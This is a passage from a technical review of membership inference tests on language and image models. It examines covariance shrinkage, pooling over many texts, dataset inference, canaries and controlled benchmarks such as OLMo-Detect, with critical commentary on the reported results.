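Statisticians met the same problem in genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* cites Bickel and Levina's finding that a classifier can overcome the problems of estimating every correlation by ignoring them all. Fan and colleagues accept this but argue that correlations are too useful to ignore.

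Rossi and colleagues' compromise is shrinkage, which mixes the ordinary estimate *S* with a much simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\bar{v}\,I$$

Here *v̄* is the average variance of the token losses and *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At α = 0 the tester uses the ordinary estimate, and at α = 1 the tester assumes that all token losses are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Rossi and colleagues choose α with oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS), a method from *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* (Chen, Wiesel and colleagues, 2009). OAS aims to minimise the expected squared error of the whole matrix, assuming normal data.

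With 63 models and 128 tokens of equal variance, OAS sets α to about 0.87 if every pair of tokens has a true correlation of 0.05, and to about 0.30 if that correlation is 0.2. It therefore keeps strong, widespread correlations and removes most of the weak ones.

OAS shrinkage also changes the variances. Suppose two tokens have variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.8. With α = 0.5, the variances become 3.25 and 1.75 and the correlation becomes 0.34. The tester then gives too much weight to the noisy token and too little to the reliable one. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) describes how, as a similar form of shrinkage increases, the classifier approaches one that treats the variables as independent with equal variances. A method that treats tokens as independent but keeps each one's variance therefore differs from OAS with more shrinkage, and may do better.

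The paper's direct evidence for correlation is weaker than it looks. Estimates without correlations stayed far from the matrix measured across 484 Pythia models, but that matrix was itself an ordinary estimate, based for each text on the roughly 242 models that had trained on it. If all 128 tokens were independent with a variance of 1, chance correlations alone would put the measured matrix about 8.2 from the true one, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. The true matrix would be only 11.3 from the zero matrix. OAS gets close to the measured matrix partly because its shrinkage fades as the number of models grows. A better test is whether modelling correlation improves detection.

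### One matrix or two

LiRA allows members and non-members to have different variances (heteroscedasticity). Rossi and colleagues also tried a homoscedastic version, in which the two groups share one covariance matrix. (One passage in the paper swaps these terms.) The tester subtracts each group's mean and estimates a single matrix from all the models, which doubles the data used for the estimate.

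Sharing also makes the test simpler. The squared terms cancel, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio becomes a weighted sum of the token scores:

$$\log \Lambda = \boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(\mathbf{s} - \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{in}} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{out}}}{2}\right)$$

These are the best weights from the two-token example. With separate matrices, the squared terms remain, and a poor variance estimate can make evidence against membership look like evidence for it. Suppose a token's "out" scores have mean 0 and an estimated standard deviation of 0.5, which happens to be too small, and its "in" scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The target's score is −2, which means the token was unusually hard for it and should count against membership. But −2 is four standard deviations from the "out" mean and three from the "in" mean, so the likelihood ratio is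 about 17 in favour of membership. With a shared standard deviation of 0.79, the ratio is about 0.02.

With sharing, the tester gives up any evidence in the variances themselves, such as the variance contraction described in the first section. This is probably a good trade when there are few reference models. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) identifies variance estimation as a main bottleneck in that setting. Its attack, BaVarIA, keeps a variance for each example but stabilises it with a Bayesian prior. BaVarIA matched LiRA or, on average, improved on it across 12 test settings and seven different numbers of reference models.

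### What each change adds

Rossi and colleagues used PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which people describe themselves. They trained a small two-layer LSTM from scratch for ten passes and fine-tuned Pythia 1B for seven. For each architecture, they ran one experiment with 10,000 ordinary canaries from the dataset's test split and another with 10,000 canaries made of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each canary was in the training data of exactly half of the 64 models.

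The table shows the share of members found at an FPR of 0.01%. "Correlated tokens" means that the tester estimated the matrix with OAS.

| Scores | Variances for members and non-members | Pythia, ordinary | Pythia, random tokens | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average (naive LiRA) | Separate | 2.72% | 89.66% | 0.01% | 4.33% |
| One average | Shared | 4.09% | 91.26% | 0.01% | 88.25% |
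| Independent tokens | Separate | 2.37% | 99.18% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Independent tokens | Shared | 20.72% | 99.30% | 0.04% | 95.00% |
| Correlated tokens | Separate | 13.81% | 99.57% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Correlated tokens | Shared | 18.81% | 99.37% | 0.87% | 30.72% |

An FPR of 0.01% is a very strict threshold. Each target had about 5,000 non-members, so it allows an average of about half a false positive per model, or about 32 across all 64 targets. A few unusual non-members can therefore change these results a lot.

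For Pythia with ordinary canaries, a test that ignores correlation performed best. Sharing the variance while keeping one average raised detection only from 2.72% to 4.09%, and using separate token scores without sharing the variance lowered it from 2.72% to 2.37%. Making both changes raised it to 20.72%. Adding correlations then reduced it to 18.81%, and at an FPR of 0.1% the drop was larger, from 37.0% to 31.0%.

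Modelling the tokens as correlated did much better than modelling them as independent when the variances were separate (13.81% against 2.37%), but that doesn't prove that modelling the correlations helped. OAS also pulls each token's variance towards the average, which would improve some of the bad variance estimates even if every true correlation were zero.

The LSTM with ordinary canaries provides the best evidence for modelling correlations. The test that treats tokens as independent, with shared variances, found 0.04% of members, while the test that models correlations found 0.87%, or about 44 of 5,000 members per model. The paper's headline claim of finding up to 87.5 times as much memorisation comes from comparing this second result with naive LiRA's. The ratio is so large because naive LiRA found only 0.01% of members, exactly what guessing would achieve. The equivalent ratio for Pythia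 is 6.9, and it would have been 7.6 without modelling correlations.

With random tokens, modelling correlation made the test on the LSTM much worse. Sharing the variance alone raised the single-score test from 4.33% to 88.25%. Treating tokens as independent raised the result further to 95.00%, but modelling them as correlated gave only 30.72%. The correlated test also did worse at a threshold looser than the strictest one, with 70.7% at an FPR of 0.1% compared with 98.8% for independent tokens. The paper's claim that accounting for correlations "never truly hurts" is therefore wrong. So is its claim that single-score tests always do worse than sequence-aware ones, since the single-score test with shared variance beat the correlated test by 58 percentage points.

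Naive LiRA's 4.33% is also misleading on its own. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same test found 92.5% of members. Most members were easy to separate from most non-members, but a few non-members had scores so extreme that the stricter threshold excluded nearly all members. Bad variance estimates, as in the example above, probably caused these extreme scores.

Modelling correlations may hurt here because random tokens have no common subject to make their losses move together. Rossi and colleagues advise using the independent version when the true covariance matrix is close to diagonal. OAS may also have distorted the variances by shrinking them towards a common value. Shrinking towards a matrix that keeps each token's own variance would separate the two explanations. If performance recovered, the equal-variance target caused the problem.

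Scoring tokens separately and sharing the variance produced most of the gain on Pythia, without modelling correlation. On the LSTM, modelling correlation helped with ordinary text but hurt with random tokens. A tester should therefore check whether it helps before using it. This is easy to do with the reference models because the tester knows what each one trained on, and so can try both versions on them before scoring the real target.

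Rossi and colleagues also tried shortening the list of scores. Using all 128 tokens worked best for Pythia with ordinary canaries, but keeping only the two tokens with the smallest losses worked best for the LSTM. They compare this to Min-K%, although Min-K% keeps the tokens with the largest losses.

Fan and colleagues suggest another way to shorten the list. In an example with 1,000 equally correlated variables, only ten of which differ between the groups, they keep those ten and add ten of the others. With the best weights, these 20 variables do nearly as well as all 1,000. For a text, this would mean keeping the tokens that training shifts most, plus others that help estimate the noise in those tokens' losses. A matrix for 20 tokens has 210 entries instead of 8,256, though the tester would still have to find the right tokens.

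### How many reference models

Rossi and colleagues used the 484 Pythia models to measure how detection changed with the number of reference models. Single-score tests peaked at 32 reference models, while tests that used the whole list kept improving as the number grew. With fewer than 16 models, one average score with a shared variance was slightly better than anything else.

This pattern could arise without any correlation between token losses. A test that weights every token has to estimate 128 separate effects of training, and the errors add up. Suppose the token losses are independent and a test using the exact effects would separate members from non-members by 3 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, using estimated effects reduces the separation to about 1.4 standard deviations with 15 reference models, 2.2 with 63 and 2.8 with 483. If the exact effects would give a separation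 of only 1 standard deviation, using estimates reduces it to about 0.17, 0.33 and 0.70, respectively.

A plain average avoids these errors because its weights are fixed. If training shifts every token's loss by a similar amount, the average can beat badly estimated weights, even with dozens of models. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* describes the same effect, in which errors in the estimated means can make a classifier no better than guessing, even when it ignores correlations and the two groups are perfectly separable.

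*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* recommends matching the complexity of the attack to the number of reference models. This fits the Pythia results well. A tester with ten models should probably use one score and a shared variance, while a tester with 60 has enough to use separate token scores.

Covariance estimates can be unreliable even when the matrix is small. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) attacked models that predict brain recordings and household electricity use. They described each forecast with six measures, such as its mean squared error and how well it captured the trend. The covariance matrix of these measures has only 21 separate entries, but they couldn't estimate it reliably with 64 reference models, so they treated the measures as independent. Several of the measures are probably so strongly correlated that the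 matrix is hard to invert.

Their version of LiRA often beat the best single measure when the reference models could train on the records in question, though other attacks usually did better. Johansson and colleagues expect a version that models correlations to improve on it. They also overstate how many models earlier work on text needed for stable estimates, putting it at more than 400. Rossi and colleagues obtained all the results in the table above with 64 models and shrinkage, and used the larger set to study the effect of adding models.

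### Predicting images pixel by pixel

Rossi and colleagues also tested PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model that generates an image one pixel at a time. They trained 64 copies on CIFAR-10 and used test images as canaries. A 32-by-32-pixel image is a sequence of 1,024 predictions, so its covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, but the tester still had only 63 reference models.

All six versions of the test performed close to chance. At an FPR of 0.1%, they found between 0.10% and 0.11% of members. At an FPR of 1%, only the versions that modelled correlations between tokens did better than chance. Rossi and colleagues attribute this to stronger interactions between pixels than between words, and show a covariance matrix for the first 64 pixels with clearly non-zero values off the diagonal. Neighbouring pixels very plausibly share noise, but non-zero values alone are weak evidence of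 this, since any covariance matrix estimated from so few models will have them.

The models had probably memorised very little. Rossi and colleagues trained them for 50 passes to save computation, compared with 5,000 in the original PixelCNN++ work, and describe them as slightly under-trained. *ICAS* (2025) reports that membership tests designed for language models also work poorly on newer autoregressive image generators. But it finds training images easier to detect in larger models, and in models that generate an image at successively finer scales. PixelCNN++ after 50 passes is therefore a poor guide to how much current image generators leak about their training images.

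## Pooling evidence over many sequences

The tests so far are designed to get more evidence from one text. A tester with many texts from the same source can instead average a weak test's scores over all of them.

### The square-root rule

Suppose membership raises a sequence's score by 0.05 standard deviations. A tester who judges one sequence at a time gets an AUC of 0.51 and is right 51% of the time. Now suppose the tester has 500 sequences and knows that either all of them are members or none are. Averaging the scores leaves the shift at 0.05, but if the sequences are independent, it divides the standard deviation by √500, or about 22. Member sets and non-member sets are then 1.12 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.79 and the right answer 71% of the time. In general, if *d* is the separation for one sequence, the separation for *n* independent sequences is

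$$d_n = d\sqrt{n}$$

This assumes that the scores are independent and that the tester knows how non-members would score. As with the tokens of a single text, correlation limits the gain, and the separation cannot exceed *d*/√ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores in a set. If the comparison texts are slightly harder than the texts being tested for a reason unrelated to membership, the resulting bias also grows with √*n*.

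The table shows both effects for *d* = 0.05. The last column gives the share of non-member sets that the tester wrongly flags when aiming for 5%. It assumes that the sequences are independent and that the comparison set is harder by 0.05 standard deviations, the same size as the effect of membership.

| Sequences | Separation, independent | Separation, correlation 0.01 | False positives with a biased comparison set |
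|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.5% |
| 500 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 30% |
| 5,000 | 3.54 | 0.50 | 97% |

A bias too small to notice in one sequence therefore ruins the test on 5,000. Collecting more text makes it worse.

### Groups of 500 translations

Hisamoto and colleagues tried pooling after Bob failed to classify single translated sentences. Bob made 6,000 training groups of 500 sentences each, either all members or all non-members of his reference models' training data. For each group, he recorded a histogram of the sentences' BLEU scores, with bins 0.01 wide, and one BLEU score for the whole group. He then trained the same five types of classifier as before.

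| Classifier | Accuracy, Bob's held-out models | Accuracy, Alice's model | Accuracy, Alice's model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 68.1% | 50% | 59% |
| Decision tree | 64.4% | 52% | 61% |
| Naive Bayes | 70.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.5% | 51% | 50% |
| Neural network | 70.0% | 50% | 52% |

The gain on Bob's own models is about what the square-root rule predicts. Three of his single-sentence classifiers were right about 51% of the time on these models, and for groups of 500 the rule predicts 71%.

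On Alice's model, the classifiers labelled almost every group a member. Her system translated better than Bob's models, with a BLEU score of 42.6 on a standard news test compared with their average of 38.6. The classifiers had learned to treat a high BLEU score as a sign of membership, so they mistook her better translations for memorised ones. Averaging over a group can't correct this error because all the sentences share the advantage.

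The correction subtracts the average BLEU difference between Alice's model and Bob's from the features. Bob could estimate this difference by sending Alice other sentences and comparing her translations with his models'. The correction moves Alice's scores back to the range where Bob's classifiers learned to separate members from non-members, but adds no evidence of membership. It helped only two of the five classifiers. Alice's 50,000 test sentences make only 100 groups, so chance can move each accuracy by about five percentage points. An accuracy of 61% is therefore weak evidence that the attack works on her model.

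Bob could also rank the groups by score and label the top half as members, which cancels any advantage that all the groups share. But he would have to know that half of them are members.

Pooled scores with a fixed threshold tend to fail in an all-or-nothing way. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) tested pooled versions of the average loss and other simple scores on language models. The resulting F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of members found, were often exactly 0, 0.667 or 1. A test that flags every set as a member scores 0.667 when half the sets are members.

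### Whole documents

A book is a ready-made set of sequences. Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, tested whether OpenLLaMA, an open language model with a known training set, had trained on particular books and scientific papers. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the document into pieces of 128 tokens and get the model's probability for each token.
2. Adjust each probability for how common the token is.
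3. Sort the adjusted values into a histogram with 1,000 bins.
4. Give the histogram to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, trained on documents known to be members or non-members.

The AUC was 0.856 for books and 0.678 for papers. At an FPR of 1%, the method found 18.8% of the member books and 5.9% of the member papers. Attacks designed for short sequences reached an AUC of at most 0.57 when applied to whole documents.

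Meeus and colleagues later added a note that these results may come from differences between the two groups of documents rather than from memorisation. The member books were in the online library Project Gutenberg by February 2019, and the non-member books were added later. Restricting both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910 made their publication dates similar but didn't make the groups alike in other ways.

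The adjustment in step 2 adds to the doubt. In the best version, the value for each token is

$$-\log\frac{1-(p_{\max}-p)}{f}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the correct token, *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the model's top prediction, and *f* is the token's frequency in the tester's collection. Whenever the model ranks the correct token first, *p* equals *p*<sub>max</sub> and the value is log *f*, whatever the model's confidence. Much of the histogram therefore reflects which words the book uses. Without the adjustment, the same histogram had an AUC of only 0.566 for books. A classifier trained on word frequencies alone would show how much of the 0.856 AUC depends on the model.

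### Users whose texts fine-tuned a model

Song and Shmatikov had already pooled a user's texts using rank histograms, but their method needed reference models. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler score that needs only the fine-tuned model and its base model. The score is the log-probability under the fine-tuned model, calibrated against the base model and averaged over the user's texts.

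The tester can use a user's emails or comments even if the model did not train on them, because the tester is checking whether the model has adapted to the way that user writes. In the experiments, the tester had a tenth of each user's texts, all held out of training.

For a fine-tuned model with 125 million parameters, the AUC for detecting users was 0.88 for senders of Enron emails, 0.66 for news websites (each counted as a user) and 0.56 for Reddit users. Kandpal and colleagues show that users are easier to detect if they contribute a larger share of the data or write less like everyone else. The Enron data had only 136 users, compared with 5,194 in the Reddit data, and the Enron emails contain names and signatures. Adding the same ten-token phrase to all of a Reddit user's texts raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65.

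More texts helped much less than the square-root rule predicts. On the news data, one text per user gave an AUC of 0.620 and 50 gave 0.681. If the texts had been independent, 50 would have given about 0.98. A correlation of about 0.4 between the scores of a user's texts would explain the gap between 0.681 and 0.98, although users may also vary in how strongly training affects their scores. Kandpal and colleagues assume independent texts when deriving their score, but acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for cases such as email threads.

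Protecting individual texts doesn't fully protect the user who wrote them. Differentially private training that limited the influence of each email, but not of each sender, lowered the attack's AUC on the Enron emails only to between 0.65 and 0.68 and made the model noticeably worse.

### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, turned pooling into a statistical test for copyright disputes. The person making the claim supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a held-out set from the same source that the developer can't have seen. The test then works as follows:

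1. Split each set into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in part A, including the loss, Min-K%, compression-based scores and comparisons with reference models.
3. Fit a linear regression that uses these scores to tell suspect texts from held-out ones. This gives more weight to the scores that work on this kind of text.
4. Apply the regression to part B, and use a t-test to check whether the average result differs between the suspect and held-out texts.

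The t-test gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the two sets were alike. Maini and colleagues applied the test to 20 parts of the Pile and to Pythia models, using 1,000 texts from each set. With the 12-billion-parameter model, the test correctly flagged the training texts in all 20 parts at a threshold of 0.1, often with p-values below 10<sup>−30</sup>. For more than half the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The test gave no false positives when both sets were non-members.

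That last check was easier to pass than it looks. It used half as many texts, which makes a small difference between the sets harder to detect. Maini and colleagues also repeated the test on ten random splits and combined the p-values as

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)$$

Ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40, and the combined p-value falls below 0.1 only if the ten average about 0.01. The rule is cautious, which is sensible when the result is used to accuse someone.

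The weakness is in step 3, where the regression can learn to separate the suspect texts from the held-out ones using any consistent difference between them, including differences unrelated to membership.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) extends the method to single documents and to collections. It fits the weights on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members rather than on the disputed texts. The final comparison still needs suitable non-members.

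### Where dataset inference gives false positives

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that a random split of one author's work can cause a false positive. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on two sets of posts that the model had not trained on. The test wrongly reported training every time, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took more.

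They attribute this to a shift in content between the sets. Correlation is a more likely cause, because random shuffling rules out any systematic shift.

The t-test treats passages as independent, but passages from the same post share a subject. With 25 passages per post and a correlation of 0.2 between them, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 25%. The regression can raise this rate further by learning the subjects of particular posts, if passages from the same post fall in both A and B. Treating each post as a single observation would show how much of the problem is due to correlation.

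Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found a different kind of false positive in tests for benchmark leaks. They used each benchmark's published test questions as the held-out set for its training questions. OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of MMLU (general knowledge) or DROP (reading comprehension). Dataset inference flagged all three at all three model sizes, so its correct results on GSM8K are weak evidence that it can detect training. The false positives probably arose because training and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

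Zarzecki and colleagues also tried the test on seven medical models that had trained on the training questions of MedQA, a medical benchmark, and it failed to detect this in any of them. Across all their experiments, the test was right in 105 of 144 cases.

### Doing without a held-out set

Zhao and colleagues proposed generating the held-out texts. They cut the suspect texts into short snippets, fine-tune a language model on some of them, and have it write new endings for the rest. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the held-out set. Since generated text differs from real text, they train two classifiers to tell the sets apart, one using only the words and the other also using the target model's membership scores. If the second does significantly better, they conclude that the target trained on the real texts.

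On the blog, this method correctly classified both members (p = 0.01) and non-members (p = 0.13). It was also right on all 16 reported parts of the Pile at a threshold of 0.05. At the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used, it would have wrongly flagged four of the 16 non-member sets as members.

Those four cases point to a flaw in the reasoning. The small word-based classifier misses some differences between real and generated text, so a large model's loss may help to recognise generated text even if the model never trained on the real version. The second classifier can then do better without any membership signal.

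The method also needs a lot of text. With 2,000 documents from each source, Zarzecki and colleagues got the right answer in 12 of 32 cases, fewer than expected from guessing. The generated endings were so poor that the word-based classifier had an AUC of 0.79–0.90, so the membership scores could add little. With a generator trained on nearly all the available text, the method was right in 23 of 32 cases.

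They also tested CoDeC, which needs no held-out set. It places another text from the same dataset before each text and counts how often this makes the model less confident. The theory is that examples help less with familiar material. CoDeC flagged every set of Pile texts in their first experiment as training data, whether or not the model had trained on it. It can tell broad sources apart, but it can't tell which parts of a single source were used for training.

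*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) uses only the model's output tokens, not their probabilities. At a threshold of 0.1, its method gave a false positive on two of the smaller GPT-Neo models and none on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

### What a positive result means

A pooled result describes the set as a whole. An average shift of 0.05 standard deviations over 500 texts could mean that training left a faint trace on all of them, or that the developer used only 25 and training shifted each of those by a full standard deviation. Dataset inference can't distinguish these cases. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the share of a dataset that was used, though so far only for image generators.

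A positive result also doesn't show that any particular text leaked. In the 500-text example, a tester who looks at one text is still right only 51% of the time. User inference reveals even less about single texts, because it can succeed using only texts that the model never saw.

A negative result doesn't rule out that the model trained on a particular text either. If a model memorised a password in one of 500 texts, and this raised that text's score by three standard deviations, the average score would rise by only 0.006 standard deviations. That is about an eighth of the standard deviation of the average, so the pooled test would almost certainly miss it.

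### Making the comparison fair

Maini and colleagues suggest that authors use unpublished drafts as the held-out set. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object that a finished text differs from its drafts in quality and structure, so a model may predict the finished text better even without having trained on it.

Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on the web but not on her books would still assign the published version a higher probability than the Leo Osborne version, because its training data would include reviews, fan fiction and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter. Comparing the published text with even a perfectly matched draft would then produce a false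 positive.

Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries, which are pieces of text that the owner chooses at random and adds before publication. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article. To test a model, it compares the loss on the real number with the loss on other numbers it could have drawn. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it lands among the best *k* of *N* candidates is therefore at most

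$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

With 1,000 candidates, a test that requires a place in the top ten has a false positive rate of at most 1%. The owner doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data. The number must be meaningless and hidden from readers, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it.

Canaries also make pooling safe. If the newspaper draws a separate number for each of 500 articles, the ranks are independent when the model hasn't trained on them, however similar the articles are. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.013. An average as low as 0.46 would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests, even though few of the individual ranks would look unusual. The method doesn't work for books already in circulation without canaries, and a developer who strips hidden text from web pages would remove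 the evidence before training.

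## How much these tests detect under controlled conditions

Canaries give a fair test because chance alone decides which text goes into the training data. Most published results for pretrained language models lack this random assignment. The tester collects members and non-members after training, so any difference between the two groups can look like a sign of membership.

### Tests that never query the model

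Suppose a benchmark's members are old articles and its non-members are new ones, and 30% of the new ones mention a year too recent to appear in any old one. A rule can label texts that mention such a year as non-members and all others as members, without access to the model. It ranks 30% of non-members below every member and ties the rest with the members, so its AUC is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, at least as high as that of many attacks that query the model.

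Researchers call such a rule a blind baseline. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr found that these rules outperformed the attacks. The text-only classifier that matched the average loss on arXiv and GitHub in the CAMIA tests was also a blind baseline. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), the conference version of the 4,000-model study described earlier, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues note that attacks had reached AUCs of about 0.8 on benchmarks split by date. In controlled tests, the same kinds of attack often barely beat guessing.

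Duan and colleagues removed the difference in dates by taking both MIMIR's members and its non-members from the Pile, and most AUCs were then below 0.6. But Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026; not the Shi who proposed Min-K%) object in *OLMO-DETECT* that MIMIR's filter keeps non-members even when up to 80% of their 13-grams occur in the training data. A stricter filter, however, keeps only unusual non-members, as described earlier.

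### Training the models from scratch

Hayes and colleagues avoided both problems by training their own models. They drew a fixed pool of web texts from C4, a public collection, and trained each GPT-2-style model on a random half of it. Every text was a member for some models and a non-member for others, so a blind test could do no better than chance. The largest pool held about 100 million texts, whereas earlier studies with strong attacks had used fewer than 100,000.

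The main experiment followed ordinary practice by training each model for one pass over its data, with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. LiRA used 128 reference models, half of them trained on the text in question.

| Parameters of the target model | AUC after one pass |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
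| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

More reference models would hardly have helped. In a separate test on the 140-million-parameter model, using 256 reference models trained on the text instead of 128 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

The table is poor evidence about model size, because the larger models also trained on more texts. When Hayes and colleagues trained every size on 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more at every FPR they tested. Training settings also matter a lot. In another experiment, with a different learning rate, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass instead of 0.678.

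For a model with 140 million parameters trained for one pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million training texts and was below 0.7 with much smaller or much larger sets. This is probably because a model barely learns anything from one pass over 50,000 texts, while in a very long run later texts overwrite the traces of earlier ones.

Repetition had the clearest effect on AUC, raising it from 0.620 to 0.744 in the two-pass experiment described earlier. But at very low FPRs, where few non-members are mistaken for members, LiRA found no more members after the second pass than after the first.

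### Which texts leave a trace

Texts from the end of training were easier to detect. For much of the run, LiRA gave members an average membership probability close to 0.5, and the average rose only for texts seen near the end. An auditor is therefore more likely to detect data that the developer added late in training.

The most detectable texts were also longer than average and had more unusual words. Longer texts provide more token losses, and unusual words provide more evidence, for the reasons given in the previous sections.

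Texts that were easy to detect were not necessarily easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues estimated the probability that the model would correctly continue each of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for 50 tokens. For most of these texts, members and non-members alike, it was below about 10<sup>−43</sup>. The highest probability was 0.0067, so a tester would need about 340 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting that text. In the first version of the study, the researchers gave this number as about 230,000, apparently because they mistook a natural logarithm for a base-ten one.

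These results don't set an upper limit on how well attacks that use the whole sequence of token losses could perform, because LiRA scored each text by its overall loss. Nobody has tested pretrained models at this scale with the versions of LiRA that use separate token losses, which is the most obvious gap in the evidence.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

Hayes and colleagues also trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same texts, changing only their order. LiRA's AUC stayed at about 0.75 for every copy, but its classifications of individual texts varied. At an FPR of 2%, for 18.4% of members, LiRA flagged the text in about half of the copies and missed it in the rest. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of its correct flags were on such members.

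They go too far in describing these verdicts as coin flips and arguing that even a correct one doesn't show reliable inference about that text. Only about 0.03% of non-members were flagged in half of the copies, so if the two groups are equally large, a text with this record is roughly 600 times as likely to be a member as a non-member. A flag from one model also remains informative, because its precision depends on the overall true and false positive rates, which barely changed between copies.

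The experiment shows that a missing flag is only weak evidence that a text was not in the training data. The training order may explain part of this. A text that comes late in one run may come early in another, and the second model may have largely forgotten it. The "non-member" verdict is then wrong, though it roughly reflects how little of the text the model retained.

### OLMo-Detect

Training thousands of models isn't an option for models with tens of billions of parameters. OLMo-Detect, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, instead matches members and non-members as closely as possible for OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. They built it as follows:

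1. Collect possible non-members from the same sources as the training data, such as test questions or web pages that just missed the developers' quality threshold.
2. Discard any text if 20% or more of its 13-grams occur in the training data.
3. Choose members that match the remaining texts in number, length and vocabulary, and also in date and quality where these are known.
4. Train a classifier on the words alone to check that it can't separate the groups.

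The blind classifier's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for all nine kinds of data, so the matching worked, at least for vocabulary. Members may still share more phrases with other training texts than non-members do, because step 2 removes only non-members for this overlap. A member full of stock phrases would have a low loss even if the developers had left it out of the training data.

Shi and colleagues ran 18 attacks on four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fifteen of the attacks need no labelled examples, and the other three are trained on them.

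| Attack | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Loss divided by compressed size (Zlib) | 0.68 |
| CAMIA, trained on labelled texts | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.66 |
| Average loss | 0.65 |
| CAMIA, no labels | 0.65 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.56 |
| Average of the attacks that need no labels | 0.58 |

Without texts labelled as members or non-members, CAMIA's many signals from the loss sequence did no better than the average loss. With labelled texts, CAMIA did slightly better, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when those texts came from different kinds of data than the test texts.

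This may understate what the loss sequence contains, because few texts were labelled. When Shi and colleagues raised the labelled share from 10% to 50%, CAMIA's AUC rose by 0.04–0.06. That gain is larger than Zlib's lead over the average loss, though they consider it small enough to suggest that labels don't limit the method.

The benchmark also tests the idea behind WPMIA, that unfamiliar text disrupts the model's predictions more when placed before a member than before a non-member. ReCaLL, an earlier attack based on the same idea, had an AUC of 0.10 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which means it usually ranked non-members above members. Shi and colleagues explain that the added problem served as a worked example of the format and so improved the predictions for members. Because the attack's direction can reverse from one dataset to the next, a tester who doesn't already know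 which texts are members can't rely on it.

### Why mathematics problems stand out

AUC differs greatly between kinds of data, which the overall average doesn't show. For each kind, the table shows the average AUC of the eight attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60, and how many times each member occurred in the training data.

| Data | Stage of training | Copies per member | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
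| Web pages | Pretraining | 9.0 | 0.62 |
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Mathematical web pages | Pretraining | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K problems | Mid-training | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics questions from a web forum | Mid-training | 6.0 | 0.61 |
| Chat conversations (WildChat) | Fine-tuning | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K problems with worked examples | Reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 0.90 |
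| Competition problems with worked examples | Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 0.74 |

Mid-training is a later stage of pretraining on selected data. Excluding the three sets of curated mathematics problems, the average AUC for each stage was between 0.55 and 0.61. On the web pages, with about 150 members and 150 non-members, chance moves an AUC by over 0.03, so most of the smaller differences mean little.

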